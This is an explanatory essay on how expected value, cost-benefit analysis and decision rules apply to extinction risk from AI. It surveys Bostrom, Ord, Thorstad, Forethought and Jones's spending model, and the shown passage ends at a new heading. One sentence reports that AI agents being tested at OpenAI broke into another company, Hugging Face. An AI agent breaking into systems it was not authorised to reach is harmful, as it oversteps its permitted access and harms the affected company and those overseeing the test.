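# Expected value, pessimism and optimism in the debate over extinction risk from AI

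## Probability, stakes and expected value: the terms of the dispute

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or some other permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Many AI researchers put the chance between a fraction of a percent and tens of percent. People who accept the same figure still disagree about how to act on it, because the usual methods of weighing risks are hard to apply to a moderate probability of so large a loss. Some conclude that governments should halt the most advanced AI development, while others conclude that the benefits justify continuing.

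In October 2026, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) stated the expected-value argument briefly in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*. He was explaining why he had joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, was setting up. Gowers wrote that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, then that is surely worth doing, since "the expected number of lives saved is over eight million".

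About 8.2 billion people are alive, so on these numbers the expected number of lives the institute saves is 0.001 times 8.2 billion, or 8.2 million. This is an average over 1,000 cases. In 999 of them its work makes no difference to survival, and in the remaining one it saves everyone.

Gowers's calculation gives this result only if "0.1%" means an absolute reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which lowers a risk of 10% to 9.9%. A relative reduction of 0.1% lowers the same risk only to 9.99%, and the expected saving drops to about 0.8 million lives. If the starting risk is 1%, the relative reduction saves about 82,000. Anyone who quotes a relative figure must also give the starting risk, because the absolute reduction is the two multiplied together. The calculation in percentage points requires only that the starting risk be at least 0.1%, so Gowers can use it even though he says he does not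 know how worried to be.

Total risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens at all, while marginal risk reduction is the amount by which one action lowers that probability. Gowers multiplied only the marginal reduction by the world's population. He presented the reduction of 0.1 percentage points as a hypothetical and offered no evidence that mathematicians can achieve it. The figure also applies to the whole effort. If a thousand people shared the credit equally, each would account for about 8,200 expected lives saved, which would still be an extraordinary result for one career, provided the effort did lower the risk by 0.1 points.

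An expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ). Expected utility uses the same formula but replaces each value v with a utility u(v), which may give less weight to each further gain. A utility scale that does this is the usual model of risk aversion, the preference for a sure outcome over a gamble with the same expected value.

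The choice of utility scale matters when one possible outcome is human extinction. A threat that is certain to kill one person in a thousand and a threat with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone have the same expected death toll, 8.2 million. If utility is the square root of the share of humanity that survives, the certain loss lowers expected utility by 1 − √0.999, or about 0.0005, while the gamble lowers it by 0.001 × 1, about twice as much. Risk aversion of this kind gives extinction more weight than its expected death toll would, without changing the probabilities.

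### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Gowers says he means extinction by AI. Many writers mean something wider, which is hard to define. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) surveyed the possible definitions. She points out that humanity must die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down, so what matters is premature extinction. Even if *Homo sapiens* died out, descendants or successors with the same intelligence and capacity for welfare could carry on what people value. Her best definition along these lines is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

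That still leaves out outcomes that most analysts fear about as much as extinction. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilization never returns, a totalitarian regime that uses technology to hold power forever, and climate change that permanently shrinks the number of people Earth can support. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition covers these by adding the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. Toby Ord, another philosopher, shortened it in 2020 to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

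Greaves's objection to "potential" can be illustrated by adding made-up figures to her example. Suppose the future is worth 100 on a scale where immediate, painless extinction scores 0. A dictatorship then takes over the world. It has a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out, in which case the future is worth 5, and a 1% chance of falling, in which case the future is worth 100 again. The best future still open to humanity is worth 100, as before, so no potential has been lost if "potential" means the best attainable future. But the expected value of the future has fallen from 100 to 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95.

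For this reason she prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She mentions 90% as the threshold and thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Expected value is calculated here using the probabilities that the available evidence supports. Because the event itself must cause the loss, the catastrophe in the dictatorship example is the takeover, even if people only learn ten years later that the dictatorship can never fall, terrible as that news would be.

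The definition depends on a value judgment because it uses extinction as the benchmark for badness. Greaves acknowledges that some ethical views reject this benchmark. People who give strong priority to preventing suffering, or who think humans do more harm to animals than good to themselves, may not regard extinction as enormously bad. They could still count permanent tyranny among the worst catastrophes.

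### The statements of September 2026

The term p(doom) means a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It was insider shorthand until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Some readers took the exchange for marketing because it came weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. It also came two months after AI agents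 being tested at OpenAI broke into another company, Hugging Face.

Hubinger's estimate is unusually usable because he specified both an outcome and a period. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* noted that the estimate was his own and not Anthropic's, and he later said that the risk from today's models is low. People tend to lose track of both the outcome and the date as they repeat a number. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, criticized the estimate but gave its deadline as 2030, which cuts Hubinger's decade to about four years. Axios listed his number alongside a 10–20% estimate from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a 25% estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hinton was estimating the chance of extinction, while Amodei was estimating the chance of things going "really, really badly", which a person could consistently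 put at 25% while putting extinction at 2%.

A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), Sebastian Benthall asked what could possibly count as similarly bad. Greaves's list is one answer, but readers could not have inferred it from Marks's post.

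### What pessimists and optimists can disagree about

In ordinary usage, a pessimist about AI thinks a catastrophe is relatively likely, and an optimist thinks it is relatively unlikely. That estimate alone does not determine which policy to adopt. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) complains that when other philosophers dismiss AI risk, he usually cannot tell whether they think the probability is negligible or think people should ignore a non-negligible risk. His question is useful, but it leaves out two other points on which people disagree.

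Estimates of the probability of doom vary enormously, largely because people start from different evidence. *AI might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts it at a few percent and reports that a philosopher the author admires puts it at about 30%. A commenter guesses that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is about one in ten million, starting from how long a typical mammal species lasts. That method gives no special weight to the arrival of a new technology, which is what worries the other two.

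People also disagree about how much could be lost or gained. Benthall breaks risk into the probability of a hazard, the value exposed to it, and the vulnerability of what is exposed. He observes that the exposed value is, at most, every human life from the catastrophe until the sun burns out. Whether all those lives count depends on one's ethics. On an impersonal view, the welfare of all possible future people matters, including those whose existence depends on present choices. On a person-affecting view, the only interests that matter are those of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses, so the loss shrinks from trillions of possible lives to billions of actual ones.

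Benthall's formula has no term for what people lose by doing without AI. In a passage quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were saving the world, and that it did not occur to them that stopping the technology would also do harm. Greaves discusses the opposite of an existential catastrophe, an event that raises the expected value of humanity's future as much as a catastrophe would lower it. One of her possible examples is well-behaved advanced AI. Someone who thinks that outcome likely will regard a long delay as a large loss.

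The dispute also concerns how far any action would change the odds. Gowers reports that Tsimerman himself admits an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety, at least in the short term, than better mathematical theory. Coxon and Hubinger agree that AI could kill everyone, but Coxon resigned, while Hubinger stayed and wrote that he believes Anthropic "is trying its best". According to Coxon, people at the company believe they must build the technology themselves because no one else will act responsibly. If they are right about their rivals, the risk would fall little or not at all if Anthropic alone stopped.

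Finally, people may use different decision rules. One is to maximize expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. A pessimistic rule gives extra weight to the worst outcome, and an optimistic rule gives extra weight to the best. A person can adopt either rule whether they think catastrophe is likely or unlikely.

An invented example separates these disagreements. Four people are deciding whether to support a delay in AI development. All four maximize expected value and put the loss from extinction at 1,000 units. The benefits given up by delaying are an average over all outcomes.

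| | Risk without delay | Risk with delay | Expected loss averted | Benefits forgone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 8% | 20 | 5 | Delay |
| Ben | 10% | 9.9% | 1 | 5 | Proceed |
| Carla | 10% | 8% | 20 | 30 | Proceed |
| Dev | 1% | 0.2% | 8 | 5 | Delay |

Ana, Ben and Carla have the same p(doom), but only Ana supports the delay. Ben opposes it because he thinks it would barely reduce the risk, and Carla because she expects so much from AI. Dev thinks extinction is ten times less likely than they do, yet he supports the delay. Delay has the higher expected value whenever the reduction in risk multiplied by the loss exceeds the benefits forgone. Total risk only limits how large that reduction can be. It becomes decisive when the proposal is to give up AI for good, because that would remove all the risk from AI, which is worth 100 units to Ana and 10 to Dev. The decision rule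 can also change the conclusion. If Ben gave extinction ten times the weight that its probability warrants, the value he places on the delay's reduction in risk would rise from 1 unit to 10, and he would support the delay without changing his beliefs.

Agreement like Dev and Ana's happens in practice, at least on measures that demand little. The scenario *AI 2027* predicts that AI will radically transform the world within about a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts gradual change, like that brought by electricity. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both teams jointly endorsed independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and a bar on giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems. None of these requires anyone to give up much, so even a small reduction in risk would justify them. A long halt to development would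 require giving up far more, so the case for it depends on the size of the reduction in risk, the value of the future and the choice of rule.

### Four positions

The most demanding position is that the risk outweighs almost everything else, because extinction would eliminate the whole human future, so even a tiny reduction in the risk has enormous expected value.

A more modest argument for large precautions uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people alive today and valuing their lives much as governments already do.

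Others hold that some risk is worth taking because advanced AI could bring longer, healthier lives and great wealth, and people who wait will miss these benefits.

Some critics think the probabilities are too weak to guide policy. Shendruk says that data do not back p(doom). In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that trading such estimates is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI.

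## The case that extinction risk outweighs almost everything else

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit himself thought the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was "very much greater", because extinction would end humanity's future, even though the last 1% adds little to the death toll. Civilization began only a few thousand years ago, and Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. The survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could rebuild, and their descendants could live through the rest of that time.

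In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom quoted Parfit's comparison and estimated how many lives are at stake. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there is room for 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) future lives. If people colonize space, there could be at least 10³⁴ years of human life. If minds can also run on computers, there could be 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Even on the Earth-bound figure, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves an expected 100 million lives (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶).

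Bostrom then gave the largest estimate only a 1% chance of being right and calculated the expected value of cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. In *help me understand this expected value calculation*, a reader tried to repeat the calculation and could not make sense of his answer. The correct product is 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times the figure Bostrom printed. The error does not affect his argument, because either figure far exceeds the good a person could do in any other way.

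Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, concluded that safety matters far more than speed in colonizing space. He reached this conclusion even though he calculated that each second of delay in colonizing the local supercluster of galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of the future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. He wrote that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a utilitarian, who aims at the greatest total welfare.

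In the 2013 paper Bostrom turned this into a rule of thumb he called maxipok: maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He meant it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and he accepted that there are other moral ends.

Toby Ord made the case to a wider public in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, but only a one in ten thousand chance per century of one from natural causes such as asteroids. By his estimates, almost all the danger comes from human activity, and AI is the largest source, at about one in ten. He complained that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing such catastrophes.

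The argument requires that future people count as much as present ones, that there could be vast numbers of them with lives worth living, that extinction is permanent, and that people today can lower the risk. It does not require utilitarianism. Bostrom pointed out that someone who also values friendship, beauty or noble character reaches the same conclusion, as long as they think that more of these is better and that it doesn't matter when they exist.

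People who hold a person-affecting view reject the premise about future people. Bostrom estimated that on this view each living person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, and he put that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would then be very important but would not outweigh every other concern. People who hold this view would also have a reason to develop new technology quickly, because those alive today can benefit only if it arrives in their lifetimes. Bostrom returned to this trade-off between speed and safety in 2026.

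The premise that the future could contain vast numbers of people is harder to assess than it looks, because humanity would have to survive century after century for them to exist.

### The constant-risk model

The philosopher David Thorstad studied Ord's simple model of this in *High risk, low reward*. In the model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century also carries the same probability of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction.

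Suppose humanity survives the present century. It gains v for this century. It has a probability of 1 − r of surviving the next century and gaining v again, a probability of (1 − r)² of surviving the one after that, and so on. The expected value of the whole series is

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r.

Surviving this century is worth ten centuries, counting the present one, if the extinction risk is 10% per century, and a hundred if the risk is 1%.

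Now suppose someone lowers this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risk unchanged. The probability of extinction this century drops from r to r − fr. The action has raised the chance of receiving v/r by fr, so it gains

fr × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When risk is high, halving it prevents extinction more often, but each success protects a shorter future, and the two effects cancel out. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century.

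A cut of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the persistent risk is high. A one-point cut gains 0.01 × v/r, which is 0.1 centuries if the risk is always 10% per century, but ten centuries if it is always 0.1%. Thorstad concluded that pessimism about extinction weakens the case for treating prevention as overwhelmingly important, although people usually cite it in support of that case.

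If a billion people live on Earth and extinction risk stays at 10% per century, the expected number of lives after surviving this century falls from Bostrom's 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁰. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point then saves an expected 100 lives instead of 100 million. For humanity to have even a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to average less than about one in 14 million per century.

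Extinction risk is still very important by ordinary standards under this result. A gain of 0.1 centuries is ten more years of life for the whole world, or about 82 billion years of life at today's population. Thorstad accepts that some efforts to reduce the risk may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to living people alone. He disputes the claim that preventing existential catastrophe is astronomically more valuable than fighting poverty or disease.

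He also tested whether the result holds under more generous assumptions. Suppose each century is better than the last, so that the tenth century from now is ten times as valuable as this one. If the risk stays at 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains the value of half a present century. If value grows with the square of time, the gain is 4.5 centuries, and if it grows with the cube, the gain is 60.5. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, with no growth in value, gains only five-ninths of a century.

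Faster growth is a bigger problem for Thorstad's argument. In the discussion of his forum post *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a commenter argued that this century may be worth less than a billionth of what a later century could be, judging by how little of the sun's energy people use. If the value of a century jumps a billionfold after this one and the risk stays at 10% per century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 90 million times as much as the present century, even though the risk in later centuries never falls. Thorstad replied that he had not modeled rapid growth up to a ceiling and would like to see someone do it. His paper gives reasons to doubt such growth: demographers expect the population to shrink, and a person with a million times more money is not a million times better off. Readers who expect AI to enable rapid expansion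 into space will find these reasons less convincing.

The model also assumes that an action lowers risk for a whole century. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, let the length of the effect vary, and found that an action that only postpones a danger is worth much less than one that removes it. A new government might repeal a law restricting the computing power available for AI after five years, while a shield against asteroids could last for thousands of years.

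### The time of perils

The usual way to reconcile high extinction risk with an enormous future is to suppose that the risk is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilizations that acquire the means to destroy themselves and either perish quickly or learn to control those means. If the risk is temporary in this way, humanity is living through a time of perils, after which extinction risk will fall permanently to a very low level.

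Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% this century and 0.01% in every later century. If humanity survives this century, its expected future is 10,000 centuries, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point gains 100 centuries. The same cut would gain only 0.1 centuries if the risk stayed at 10% forever. The gain shrinks if the danger lasts longer, because humanity must survive all of the dangerous centuries to reach the safe ones. The table shows the gain, in centuries, from cutting this century's risk from 10% to 9%, assuming the risk stays at 10% in any remaining dangerous centuries.

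| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 1.0 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 centuries | 0.7 | 6.6 | 66 |
| 20 centuries | 0.2 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Thorstad illustrates why the length of a dangerous period matters with the example of a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person should spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, survival is so unlikely that the money is better spent on making the remaining days pleasant.

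Pessimists think extinction risk is high because people have built unusually destructive technology. Later technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Thorstad examines three arguments that it will instead fall, and doubts that any of them supports a fall as fast and deep as the case requires.

One argument that extinction risk will fall is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it matures. Thorstad answers that even complete unity would have a limited effect. India and China each contain over 15% of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would have less than seven times as much reason to prevent extinction as one that cared only about the people of India or China. That is a large improvement, but far too small to cut the risk from 10% to 0.01%.

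Another argument, from economics, is that people should spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose. Leopold Aschenbrenner built a growth model in which this spending can eventually drive extinction risk toward zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while pessimists worry mainly about new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect them toward it. Finally, the model describes what societies should spend on safety, and they may spend much less.

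Space settlement would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates that natural causes account for very little of the risk. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth could probably reach Mars. Distance might protect people once they have settled many star systems, but Thorstad thinks that will take many millennia, and the table shows little to gain if the danger lasts that long.

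### Whether aligned AI would end the danger

Thorstad set aside the argument that matters most here, which is that AI might end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He acknowledges the possibility in a footnote but says the question is too large for his paper. A reader commenting on a summary by Riley Harris objected that AI is the main reason most people believe the time of perils hypothesis. Another replied that the paper was still useful because it showed that the case for astronomical value depends on the hypothesis, which many people had not realized.

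The Effective Altruism Forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* sets out an argument that the period of high extinction risk, much of it from AI, could be short. Some risks, such as nuclear war, recur for as long as the weapons exist, but humanity may face the danger from the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) only once. If humanity survives the transition, that risk may largely disappear. If the resulting AI is also benign and stronger than any competitor, it might suppress the other risks as well.

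Alignment alone would not guarantee this. An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals its developers or users intend, and some users intend harm. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, and the easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not any system escapes control. If thousands of groups have aligned systems that can design a pandemic, the risk after the transition could be higher than before. Lasting safety would also require preventing misuse indefinitely, and no one has shown how to do that without a dangerous concentration of power.

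But the argument does not require confidence that the danger will end. The forum post's author assigns a 5–10% probability to something ensuring humanity's long-term survival. If there is a 5% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after this century and a 95% chance that it stays at 10%, a one-point cut gains 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 5.1 centuries. That is 51 times the gain under persistent risk, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% case.

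Uncertainty about the risk has a similar effect even if the risk never changes. The Stern Review, a British government study of climate economics, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% per year, or about 10% per century. At that rate, humanity has a 99.3% chance of dying out within 5,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high. If 10% and 1% per century are equally likely, surviving this century is worth 10 or 100 centuries, for an average of 55. A known, constant risk of 1.8% per century would give the same value, and that is well below the 5.5% average of the two rates.

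The 5% figure is a judgment. When another reader asked why it should not be 0.5% or 50%, the post's author answered that 0.5% seemed too low and that the true figure might be above 10%. At 0.5%, the one-point cut still gains about 0.6 centuries, which is six times the gain under persistent risk but far from astronomical.

Commenters on Thorstad's post tried to make a better case from history. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so the risk must have been low for most of that time. One commenter reasoned that anyone who thinks the risk is high now already believes it has changed once, and that a return to the old level is no stranger than a permanent rise. Another replied that steady growth in risk, rare sudden jumps and slow oscillation would all leave the next few centuries dangerous. The first commenter admitted overlooking oscillation, but still thought it unreasonable to give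 the time of perils a minuscule probability. That seems right, and it is enough to stop Thorstad's result from refuting the case for astronomical value, but it does not establish the fall in risk on which that case depends.

### What survival would lead to

A further objection is that avoiding extinction soon may not make the best futures much more likely. Lowering the chance that humans die out by 2050 makes an almost empty future less likely, but the probability could shift mainly to futures that are only slightly better, such as one in which the last person dies in 2051. The future's expected value comes almost entirely from the astronomically good outcomes, so the gain is small if their probability hardly changes.

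One reply compares humanity to a healthy 22-year-old stranded on a desert island, who can escape only by a dangerous week-long journey on a raft. Making that week safer adds decades to the person's life expectancy, because they face few other dangers. The reply works only if humanity's danger is similarly concentrated in a short period, as the time of perils hypothesis claims. It also requires that rescue leave the person healthy. If the castaway could instead wait two months for a ship that is certain to come, but the wait would permanently damage their health, waiting would make them more likely to survive the island but less likely to live a long life.

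Policies to prevent extinction can involve the same trade-off. This is central to the case against maxipok that Forethought, a research group, makes in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). The paper accepts longtermism, the view that what matters most about today's most important decisions is their effect on the far future. But it denies that longtermists should therefore concentrate only on existential risk.

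Its main example is a world in which terrorists could use biological weapons to kill everyone. Creating a strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also make the world more authoritarian and less diverse, permanently reducing the future's value by 5%. If a future without the government is worth 100 when humanity survives, its expected value is 99, compared with a certain 95 with the government. Following Maxipok would still mean creating the government, even though this lowers the future's expected value.

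Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Bostrom has suggested that sufficiently good civilizations would tend to converge on the best path. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is morally best and not care, or might deliberately avoid learning it. People with different values might also divide up space. If half of them used their share well and half wasted theirs, the future would have about half its possible value.

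Another defense is that value has an upper limit. A world of a hundred billion happy, free people might already be close to the best possible, so almost any decent future would be nearly as good as the best one. But badness does not seem to have a limit, since a world of extreme suffering becomes much worse when it is ten times larger. Bad futures would then vary enormously in how bad they are, and someone could do a great deal of good by making them less bad without changing the chance of survival.

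These arguments matter only if people can make lasting improvements. Forethought suggests delaying decisions that will be hard to reverse, adding clauses to treaties that require later generations to renew them, and preventing any one country or company from controlling the most capable AI. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point raises the expected value of the future as much as making the future 1.1% better if humanity survives. The paper does not estimate whether any of its proposals would achieve a 1.1% improvement, so its claim that they rival risk reduction is plausible but unproven.

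Bostrom can reply that he never meant maxipok as an exact rule, and that he said the idea of existential risk is less useful if futures vary continuously between good and bad. Much of what Forethought wants to prevent also counts as existential catastrophe under a broad definition. A permanent dictatorship that destroyed half the future's expected value would qualify under the looser of the two thresholds Greaves considered. The disagreement is mainly about smaller permanent losses, such as the 5% in the world-government example.

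A defender of maxipok could also argue that those smaller losses will fade, because no constitution or treaty lasts for millions of years, while extinction does. Forethought's first answer is that if only extinction has permanent effects, the priority should be the survival of any civilization that began with humans. AI systems that replaced humans might count as one, so the argument would not support work on alignment. Its second answer is that AI could make institutions permanent by copying itself, checking the copies for changes and enforcing the same constitution indefinitely. The same abilities would let an aligned AI keep extinction risk low for millions of years, so anyone who relies on AI to end the time of perils must allow that it could preserve a mediocre settlement for just as long.

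## The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people alive today

Extinction would kill the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today, a loss that does not depend on any view about the far future. Governments use cost-benefit analysis every year to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths from road accidents and pollution. Several writers have applied the same method to global catastrophes and concluded that governments spend far too little on preventing them.

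### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average the money would save one of them. The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $10 million. This is a price for small changes in risk, not a sum anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley explain that researchers estimate the value by asking people what they would pay or by observing their choices. For example, workers demand higher wages for dangerous jobs, and households buy smoke alarms. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

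In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts by valuing a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per head (about $85,000). Safety is worth this much because it protects all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 for an average American. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years away, Jones reckons that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate. That is the value of removing the whole risk, so a program that removes a tenth of it is worth a tenth as much.

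### Jones's spending model

In the model, a representative person has income y and divides it between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of a period of T years. Its probability, δ(x), falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the utility of consumption during the period, V is the utility of the rest of the person's life if humanity survives, and β discounts that later utility. At the best level of spending,

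u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

The left side is the utility of one more dollar of consumption now. The right side is the reduction in extinction risk from spending that dollar on safety, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. As long as the right side is larger, the person should spend more on safety.

Writing s for the share of income spent on safety, Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three factors:

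s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)c).

The first factor, η, is the effectiveness of spending, defined as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the size of the risk, and the third is the value of remaining life, measured in years of current consumption. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

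Jones considers it plausible that η is at least 0.01 and takes 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the risk over two decades. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which he treats as a lower bound on the share of GDP to spend. He described spending at least this much as "likely optimal" in his January 2025 draft but changed this to "could be optimal" by the March version.

A fuller answer requires an assumption about how risk responds to money. Jones uses

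δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α determines how quickly money removes it. In his baseline the risk is 1%, money can remove half of it, and spending equal to one full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The danger arrives after ten years. Someone with 40 years left to live will then have only 30, so he lowers the value of life to $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting. Utility flattens as consumption grows, so each further dollar spent on safety is a greater sacrifice than the last.

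With these numbers, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table gives Jones's results when he changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
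| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Future generations count | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The last row adds a future population the same size as today's. Jones values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of an average adult, so the total value at stake triples. Adding these people nearly doubles the best level of spending, though they are far fewer than the trillions of future lives in the longtermist argument.

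Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was zero, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The average rose to 18.4% when future generations were also counted. It rose to 20.7% when only people alive today were counted but the risk could be as high as 10%.

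### Whether the baseline pays for itself

Jones's baseline result conflicts with the simple calculation he starts from. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000 per person. It lowers the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, so by that calculation the spending is not worthwhile.

The reason appears to be a mismatch of units. Under a rule Jones derives, the best spending is zero if the product of three numbers is below 1. The numbers are the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the number of years in the period (10), and the value of eliminating all the removable risk (0.6 years of GDP). In the baseline, the product is 3. It would fall below 1 if the initial risk were 0.1%, or if spending were one-fifth as effective.

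But the factor of 10 does not belong in the rule, because a year's GDP is the same cost whether people pay it at once or over ten years. Without that factor, spending a year's GDP yields half of a benefit worth 0.6 years of GDP, or 0.3 years. The model counts ten years of consumption as one unit but measures the value of life in single years, which overstates the value of life tenfold relative to the cost of safety.

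If both are in the same units and nothing else changes, a 1% risk justifies no spending, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the initial risk reaches about 2.4%. The best level of spending is 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5% and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. The rough lower bound of 1.8% also falls to 0.18% if the spending continues for ten years, and the averages from the simulations are too high for the same reason.

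A high p(doom), such as Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade, therefore still justifies large spending. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% or 10%, but its questions were about long-run outcomes, while his model requires the risk for the coming decade. Someone who puts that risk at 1% would have to believe that safety spending is more effective than Jones assumes in order to justify spending heavily on it.

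### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones supports his conclusion by pointing to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He argues that if this made sense, large spending on a comparable risk from AI may make sense too.

By the same proportion, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years. This is much less than the model's baseline, though still a huge sum. The estimate assumes that money would be as effective against AI risk as staying home was against the virus.

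Jones acknowledges that the analogy has many limitations. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated that Americans would have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid a mortality risk of 0.44%. The virus was also already killing people, so the public could see the danger and learn which precautions helped, whereas no comparable record exists for extinction by AI.

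### Governments' own methods

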